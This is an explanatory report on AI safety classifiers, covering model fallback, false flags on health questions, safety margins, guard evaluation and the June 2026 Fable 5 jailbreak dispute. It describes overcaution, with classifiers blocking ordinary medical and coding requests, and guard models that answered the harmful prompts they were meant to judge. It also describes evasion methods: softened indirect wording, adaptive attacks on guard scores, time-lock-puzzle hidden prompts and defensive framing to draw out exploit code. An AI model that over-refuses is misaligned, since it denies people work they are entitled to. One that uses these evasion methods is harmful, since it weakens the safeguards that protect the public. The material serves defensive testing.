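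Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic argued that this was "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Fallback also changes the best threshold. If an answer from the weaker model makes a false alarm a fifth as bad, the threshold in the formula drops from about 0.1% to 0.02%, and the developer can justify flagging many more requests. But fallback reduces $L$, because an attacker gets the weaker model's answer too. Fallback makes sense only where that answer wouldn't help much in causing harm.

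Anthropic's current settings roughly follow this principle. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without any fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious risk. The stronger Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use biology. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, with no fallback. The fallback model also has its own safeguards, so a user can be blocked twice.

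Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes some less obvious drawbacks for users. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged message is still in the conversation, so it can then trigger another fallback. The classifiers also read files, search results and the assistant's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Users who would rather edit their message than get a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching.

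Because attackers learn by trying many variations, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the answer starts, but not for cybersecurity ones. It says biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. Anyone whose biology request is blocked by mistake pays for both that request and the fallback answer.

### Telling the user, and looking more closely

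A system can tell the user about a flag or hide it. Fable 5 launched with classifiers meant to stop people using it to develop rival frontier models, and at first users weren't told when these flagged a request. After protests from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. These flagged requests now fall back openly, as flagged biology requests do.

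In a statement that the user frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because visible ones take longer to build, since people can probe them and they must therefore be robust. It could target invisible ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. An attacker who gets a notice after every flag can keep rewording a prompt until the notices stop. But a harmless user who gets no notice can't correct the mistake, and may assume a poor answer is the best the model can do.

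Even a visible fallback can mislead if the notice is easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from The Batch, reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

A flag can also send an exchange to a person. This is gentler on harmless users, because nothing has to happen to them until someone has checked the flag. The base rate limits how often a developer can do this. If checking a flag takes five minutes, the 1,090 flags in the first row of the table take 91 hours, and the 590 in the second row take 49. A person also can't usually reach a verdict before the user has read the answer. Human review is therefore better suited to finding repeated misuse and harmless requests that the reviewer model keeps flagging than to stopping a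 single dangerous answer.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on its models. Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the model behind Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task.

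In another test, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Outside experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, the specialists may have been unlucky, and no team worked without the model for comparison. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

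Anthropic said the alternative to blocking nearly everything was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It released the model to everyone, and biology users had to wait for the refined classifier.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate for medical questions in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*. Over the model's first four days, they entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches. The safeguards sent 243 (48.6%) straight to the weaker model and cut off another 21 answers partway through. The remaining 236 questions got a complete answer from Fable 5.

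The two figures can both be right, because the 5% is an average over all sessions, many of which never touch on biology. It is a poor guide to what happens to someone who has just had a diagnosis. Of 36 questions about cancer, 32 fell back, compared with 5 of 19 about mental health. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" fell back, but the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer.

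Adiniaev and colleagues worried most about the answers that stopped midway, because a reader may see a medical claim without the qualification that would have followed. They didn't record whether Opus 4.8 answered the rerouted questions, so the study doesn't show that anyone went without an answer. They also took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order and asked each one once. Reweighting the results to match the full collection of 3,173 questions barely changed the overall rate.

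Journalists found similar problems. Silicon Canals reports that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, the question "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines went to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling said the classifier was flagging new Claude Code sessions whose only message was "Hello". Since the classifiers also read files and memory, material from the researcher's work may have caused those flags, but the report doesn't establish this.

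Before replacing the classifier in August, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly get through.

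Retraining was better than raising the old threshold, which would have let through some dangerous requests along with the questions about mitochondria. It is unclear how much the change reduced recall, because Anthropic published the 85% fall in fallbacks without a matching figure for missed harmful requests. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that the blocking had become a running joke and had stopped some users' sessions in the middle of harmless tasks. After the update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, now Opus 5, and as of December Anthropic still doesn't recommend the generally available Fable models for professional biology research.

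### What the safety margin buys

A developer creates a safety margin by setting the threshold below the scores that cause real concern. For example, a developer who wants to stop requests that score above 0.5 might set the threshold at 0.2, so that requests that score between 0.2 and 0.5 make up the margin. Anthropic applies such a margin to low-risk cybersecurity requests.

The margin allows for the reviewer's mistakes. A dangerous request that should have scored 0.6 but scores 0.4 still gets flagged. The margin also absorbs weak jailbreaks. If a trick lowers every score by 0.2, a request at 0.6 drops to 0.4 and stays blocked. A request at 0.3 drops to 0.1 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreaks reported for the model by the end of June were minor in this way. A universal jailbreak would have to cross the whole margin,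 so the margin makes one harder to find but doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic made the margin for cybersecurity much larger on Fable 5 than on any earlier model, and acknowledged that this would frustrate users. Everyone benefits from the protection, but the false flags fall on people whose honest work or worries resemble the forbidden subjects. In effect, lawyers and programmers got early access because doctors and patients put up with false flags on biology. Programmers were affected too, after a cyber classifier retrained in June began flagging routine coding more often.

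The size of a margin is also hard to judge from outside, because Anthropic hasn't counted its effects consistently. The August post counts blocked requests inside the margin as false positives. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but that the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. This time it defined a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Taken literally, that excludes everything in the margin, because Anthropic intends to block it. A developer could then widen the margin, refuse more harmless users and still report a lower false positive rate. Counting every harmless request that the reviewer blocks, whether on purpose or by mistake, avoids this problem.

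Adiniaev and colleagues make the related complaint that audits look for harmful answers but rarely count the harmless questions a model's safeguards turn away. They point out that an update could double the fallback rate on ordinary health questions without anyone commenting on it. They want developers and auditors to report fallbacks and cut-off answers with every release.

In *Fable is Back*, the writer Alberto Romero objected to the margin itself. Romero argued that if a request has to look very clearly safe, ordinary users can't do much at the frontier and are in practice limited to what the fallback model can do. Users also have no say in what "abundance" and "caution" mean when a company blocks something out of an abundance of caution. Romero doubted that the public would ever again get a model without such a cap.

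Romero is right on the second point, since Anthropic set the margin and, in June, adjusted it together with the US government. But the cap has been less rigid than Romero feared. Anthropic narrowed the biology block within two months, and the cap rises when the fallback model improves. Opus 4.8 answered virologists' requests that fell back in June, and Opus 5 answers those that fall back in December. Requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques still go to Opus 4.8.

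## Testing whether the reviewer catches what the chat model would answer

Builders usually test a reviewer on a list of harmful prompts and report its recall. The chat model would refuse many of those prompts anyway, so catching them adds little protection. A reviewer can have high recall on the whole list and still miss most of the prompts that the chat model would answer.

### Two kinds of recall

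Let $a$ be the share of the harmful prompts that the chat model would answer. The reviewer's overall recall is then a weighted average:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{answered}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{refused}}.$$

If the chat model answers few of the prompts, $R$ depends almost entirely on the ones it refuses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a test in which the chat model answered 71 of 647 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 83% of the requests that the chat model refused but only 35% of those it answered. Its 77% recall on the full list hides how poorly it did on the answered requests.

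Catching a request that the chat model would refuse anyway has some value, so Karne's claim that it "adds nothing" is slightly too strong. Chat models don't always respond to the same prompt in the same way. A model that answers a request one time in ten has a 43% chance of refusing it eight times in a row, so a tester may record a refusal where a persistent attacker would get an answer. Repeated flags can also draw attention to a suspicious account. But neither benefit makes up for a reviewer missing requests that the chat model readily answers.

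### The same request in softer words

Karne's study, from September 2026, tested how wording affects the chat model and the reviewer together. A model rewrote 647 requests from three public test sets at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implied the aim, the direct version stated it, and the blunt version named the harm outright. For a theft, the indirect version might ask how a character in a story could take financial advantage of a neighbour, while the blunt version would ask for a plan to rob her. The goal, the target and the amount of detail requested had to stay the same in all three versions.

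Two models checked every set of three, and two people checked a sample of 100. The people judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sampled sets. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often put the other two in the wrong order. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

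Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer, indirect version of each. To check whether the indirect requests were milder, so that the model was right to answer them, Karne had graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 297 of the 344, or 86%, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer. Two people read a sample of 200 answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

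Karne then tested four text guards on the prompts alone, setting each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests | Misses among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
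| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

As the wording softened, Gemma answered more requests and every guard flagged fewer. At the same level of explicitness, the guards were also worse at catching requests Gemma answered than ones it refused. This held in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four guards, so the gap can't be only because Gemma answers questions on milder subjects. With a second chat model, Qwen3-32B, the best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests the model answered.

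The gpt-oss-safeguard result is less reliable than it looks. Nearly all the model's high scores are so close to 1 that rounding errors decided some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. Na found that scores bunch similarly in another guard that reasons before giving its verdict.

Lowering the threshold helped some guards much more than others. When Karne allowed each guard to flag 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard's misses among the 344 fell from 177 to 39, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. That rate of false alarms would be too high for most products. AUROC, a common summary score, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It covers all possible thresholds, so a guard can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed.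 Qwen3Guard's AUROC was 0.85 for the indirect requests, but the guard caught only 40% of them at the 1% setting.

Two probes and a version of Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector, which read Gemma's activations instead of the text, caught only 21% to 24% of the answered indirect requests. Like the text guards, they judged only the request. A reviewer that also reads the answer would have more evidence, since most of the answers contained harmful material, but Karne didn't test one. The requests were also all single messages in English, and the rewriting model refused some of the most dangerous ones, mostly about biology.

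### Bluntness mistaken for harm

Karne found that the harmfulness signal got weaker as the wording of requests softened, both in the chat model Gemma and in the guards Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3. The chat model and the guards therefore tend to overlook the same requests.

To test whether bluntness itself affects a guard's verdict, Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests. Adding this difference to the activations for indirect requests in the other half raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text hadn't changed. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated from harmless prompts alone raised the share to 96%, so the guard was responding in large part to bluntness, whatever the subject. Karne notes that the test covered only one guard and one kind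 of intervention, and says the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Why a second reviewer barely helped

Builders often add a second reviewer, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven reviewers, flagging a request if either reviewer flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

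Most of that improvement came from flagging more harmless prompts. Two reviewers that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts flagged 1.8% together, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116. When Karne made both thresholds stricter so that the pair flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the pair missed 163. All seven reviewers together missed 184, more than the best one missed alone.

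This happens mainly because each reviewer needs a stricter threshold to offset the other's false alarms. Karne attributes it to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict, but these overlapping misses explain only a small part of the result. Even if the errors of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 149 requests, hardly fewer than 153.

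Averaging the two reviewers' scores worked better for this pair, with 133 misses, but no other pair beat the best single reviewer by averaging. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its probe and text classifier as complementary. That result and this one can both be right, because Anthropic's two classifiers share a narrow policy and its text classifier also reads the answer. To know whether combining reviewers helps, a builder has to compare the combination with its best member at the same false positive rate.

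### Retraining on softened requests

Karne also tried to correct the fault in Qwen3Guard through training. Karne used 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing, including 105 that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. Karne also trained every version of the guard on harmless prompts and reset its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the same WildChat prompts.

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
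|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 0.42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 0.98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 0.64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 0.89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 0.55 |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 0.88 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.52 |

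Training on harmful requests at all three levels almost closed the gap, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Its training data had included deliberately softened wording only in requests labelled unsafe, so it learned to treat indirect wording as a warning sign. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of these false alarms and left recall at 0.89.

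That version still flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, compared with 0.4% for the original guard. But its false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts fell from 1.4% to 0.8%, so a builder who tested only those would have concluded that the retraining had no downside.

The last version in the table roughly halved these false alarms, but recall on persuasive prompts from the other test sets dropped from 0.36 to 0.23. Karne tried a simpler fix, adding 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a public collection of requests that look harmful, but average recall on the other test sets fell back to 0.44. Many OR-Bench prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as many jailbreaks do, and in that collection such prompts are always labelled safe. The guard had therefore learned to treat this indirect style as a sign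 that a prompt was safe. Avoiding this requires both harmful and harmless training examples of every style.

### Counting who refused

A test of the complete system can credit the reviewer with the chat model's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two at no extra cost. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and the chat model never sees the request. The tester can therefore count the fixed messages, $B$, then use a judge to count the chat model's own refusals, $M$, among the remaining responses. The guard's share of the refusals is

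$$\frac{B}{B+M}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this with WildGuard and two open chat models, using 100 prompts in each setting. When WildGuard read encoded requests as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 and the chat models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. When the requests arrived as images, which WildGuard can't read, it blocked none.

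In a third setting, the test software gave the guard the plain request behind the encoded one. The guard blocked 98 of 100, its share rose to 99%, and the attacks' success rate fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. No real reviewer would get this help. The mistake is easy to make because test software often stores only one version of each prompt. Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in four other published test programs. A builder can catch it by logging exactly what the reviewer received.

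None of this would have been visible from the totals alone. In another test with images, a system whose guard could read them refused all 100 requests, and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The image-reading guard made 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guard made none of the 91.

But even a large share doesn't show that the guard prevented much harm, because the chat model might have refused the same requests. The tester also needs to run the chat model without the guard, as Karne did.

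### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Public test prompts are also a weak test because a guard's developers may have trained on them or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, but 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business, research or security work, and the guards were supposed to refuse 135 of the 145.

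Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B's from 51.1% to 24.8%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, an IBM model, dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may suit products that face new attacks. But a small drop in score on new prompts can mean that a guard was poor to begin with. The guards were supposed to block 135 of the 145 new prompts, so one that blocked everything would have scored 93%. A builder should look at recall on new prompts and the false positive rate on harmless ones, and ignore the size of the drop.

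The cause of the drop is also unclear. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also avoided openly harmful terms, and in Karne's study softer wording alone sharply reduced recall. The public set contained hundreds of harmless prompts, which most guards passed easily, while the new set had only ten.

Some of the new prompts may not have mattered much. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. An ordinary chat model has no such database, so it has nothing to reveal. Young didn't test what a chat model would have answered. The paper's counts for its five sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, so the percentages may not be exact.

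Two guards sometimes answered the request they were supposed to judge. Young found this in 13.6% of the responses from Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2. The answers included manipulation scripts and complete disinformation articles. According to Young, both guards started as general-purpose assistants, and some prompts brought back the old behaviour. The percentages are approximate because Young used an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand.

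Software that accepts only a verdict keeps such an answer from the user, but anyone who can see the guard's raw output could still read it.

The template of instructions around the prompt can also change a guard's results. Young tried seven templates on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google guard, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A published score may therefore not apply to a product that uses a different template.

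### What fixed tests can establish

A fixed test takes little effort to run, so a builder can repeat it after every change to check whether the reviewer still catches the attacks it caught before. It also allows a fair comparison between two reviewers, as long as both have the same false positive rate and neither was trained on the test's prompts.

This test can't show how well the reviewer will do against someone who responds to a block by trying something else. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Attacks that adapted to the models' responses did far better, so a developer who ran only the fixed campaigns would have greatly overestimated the models' resistance.

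The same study separates a model's refusal rate from its robustness. Fable 5 seemed to resist one adaptive attack better than Opus 4.8, but much of the difference came from Fable 5 declining to engage at all. Comparisons of reviewers also need to separate refusal rate from robustness.

### What adaptive testers can establish

An adaptive tester uses knowledge of the defence to change the attack. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) measured the effect on 50 harmful prompts. One attack searched automatically only for wording that would make the chat model comply, and Llama Guard 3 flagged all of the resulting prompts as harmful. A second attack, with the same budget, also searched for wording that would lower the guard's score, and Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2%. Of the detectors tested, the paper's own did best against the second attack, but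 it caught only 24 of the 50.

The attacker in that experiment could inspect the guard's internals, which outsiders can't do with a closed reviewer. But anyone can download an open guard and practise attacks on it, so a builder who uses one unchanged should assume that attackers have a copy.

A reviewer's score against fixed attacks is an upper limit on its score against an attacker who can adapt, because that attacker can use every fixed attack and others besides. Testers should therefore know at least as much about the defence as a capable attacker could learn, and should attack the reviewer and chat model together.

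One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and the time it took to find roughly indicates how much effort an attacker needs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the British institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In one test of protections against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. In another, on a system released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method.

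That is about a 40-fold increase, but it comes from one attack on each of two systems. AISI also found that some recent systems could still be broken with simple, widely known jailbreaks, and that safeguards for subjects other than biology were often much weaker. In its data, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so a builder shouldn't expect a more capable chat model to make up for a weak reviewer.

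### What a bounty can establish

Paid bounties attract people with ideas that the builder's own testers wouldn't have. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a permanent scheme for finding universal jailbreaks in released models. The scheme also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attempts, which a private test on a separate copy of the system can't do.

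The result depends on the prizes, the rules, who takes part and how submissions are graded. In the public demonstration that Sharma and colleagues ran in February 2025, the automated grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one of the eight questions. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome without such errors. Though this share is small, one wrongly rejected submission could be the universal jailbreak that the bounty is meant to find.

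Finding no universal jailbreak in a set number of hours doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose testers find them at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

In Anthropic's earlier bounty, people spent about 3,000 hours attacking the prototype and found no universal jailbreaks. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, that result would have about a 5% chance of occurring ($e^{-3}$). The bounty therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that attackers would find about five in 5,000 hours.

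The 339 participants in the later demonstration found their one universal jailbreak after the fifth day, so Anthropic would have reported none if it had ended the demonstration that day. At that rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would find no universal jailbreak 44% of the time. The two systems were different, but the results give little reason to think that the prototype was safer.

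The formula can also make the defense look stronger than it is, because it holds only if future attackers are no better than the testers. Attackers may be more skilled, use automated tools or learn from one another. A builder can honestly report how many people tested which version, what skills and access they had, how long they spent, and what they failed to find.

### A theoretical limit on filters

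More testing can't guarantee that a reviewer will catch harmful prompts for every chat model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some chat models, any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will be unable to tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers. One version starts with a number $n$ that is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and asks for

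$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times, one step after another. The puzzle's creator can use the primes to shrink the exponent first. Take $n = 5 \times 11 = 55$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The exponent is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the creator can replace it with its remainder after division by $(5-1)(11-1) = 40$, which is 24. Both $2^{1024}$ and $2^{24}$ leave a remainder of 16. With large primes and a very large $t$, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

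In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that only the puzzle's solution reveals. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt by using the encrypted data to choose between plausible next words. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt looks ordinary. The chat model recovers the data from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that is much faster than the chat model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

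The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles of this kind are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The filter is much faster than the chat model and can't read its internals.
- The chat model is specially built to find and obey hidden requests.

The last assumption most limits the theorem's practical importance. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but gives no reason to think that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. The concern is more realistic for someone who has to filter a model from a developer they don't trust.

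A second theorem covers filters that read the answer, even ones with more computing power than the chat model. Its proof assumes that nobody can easily tell from the text whether an answer is harmful. That may be true of a complicated business plan with bad consequences, but is much less true of instructions for making a known poison. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

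They conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety and that "intelligence cannot be separated from judgment". The proofs support this if safety means a guarantee that holds for every possible model. But they don't establish how often a filter fails on a particular model, and a filter that fails on a specially built model could still stop nearly every attack on a real one. The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover probes, because a probe reads the model's internals after the model has decoded the prompt.

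Still, ordinary products also have the gap in ability that the proof relies on. AISI warns that an attacker and a capable model could converse in a language or code that a weaker reviewer doesn't understand, and a builder can test for that directly.

### A test plan

1. **Fix the versions.** Record which chat model, reviewer, instructions and threshold are in use. Log the exact text that the reviewer receives and whether each refusal came from the reviewer or the chat model.
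2. **Set the threshold on the product's own harmless traffic.** In Karne's study, thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2% to 3.6% of another public collection. Measure false positives separately on indirect requests, requests with alarming words, and requests from professions that the policy affects.
3. **Write new harmful requests and keep them private.** Base them on the reviewer's policy, write each at several levels of explicitness, and include the languages and encodings that the chat model understands. Keep them out of the training data.
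4. **Run the requests through the chat model without the reviewer.** Send each one several times. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels, because Karne's judge often failed to count answers that people considered compliant.
5. **Report recall on the answered requests, at a stated false positive rate.** Include their number. With 100 answered requests and recall near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Gemma's 12 answers to blunt requests were too few for a useful estimate.
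6. **Test combinations fairly.** If there is more than one reviewer, compare the combination with its best member while both flag the same share of harmless prompts.
7. **Let skilled testers attack the complete system.** Explain the defence to them and give them time to adapt. Count an attack as successful only if a harmful answer gets through, and record the hours, the testers' access and the near misses.
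8. **Offer a bounty to outsiders.** Publish what counts as success, have people check the automated grader's rejections, and find out whether monitoring noticed the attempts before the participants reported them.
9. **Repeat the cheaper tests after every change.** A new chat model answers a different set of requests, so the reviewer's recall on answered requests can change even if the reviewer doesn't. Add successful attacks to the fixed test, and write new private requests once developers have used the old ones to improve the reviewer.

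## Grading and repairing a failure after release

People find failures even in well-tested reviewers after release, and they don't always agree on how serious they are. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one reported jailbreak that Claude Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had also spent thousands of hours helping to attack those safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak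 for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got the chat model to continue after it refused, but in Anthropic's view this left the separate classifiers intact. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, but Anthropic doesn't treat that as a security failure and publishes its system prompts itself.

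The report that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had framed their prompts as routine defensive work to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon called administration officials about this on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

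At 5:21 p.m., the government sent an order under its export control powers, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. The order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

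### What the two sides made of the bypass

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they weren't as capable as Mythos. The official wanted any model at that level to go through the administration first, so that national security agencies could strengthen their defences. The government was therefore worried about what an attacker might do with the underlying model as well as about the flaws in Amazon's report.

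Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. Anthropic later tested this by giving the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

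Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that a model should answer them. Anthropic did not pay her for the review, according to an account that Willison (2026) quoted.

These findings are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. If a weaker model finds the same flaws, the flaws were easy to find, but the same prompts might also have got Fable 5 to find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe how extensively it tested the technique.

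The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. Anthropic says the bypass unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, but its own categories class exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The demonstration is no great danger, since Haiku 4.5 can write it too, but it is still a failure by Anthropic's published standard.

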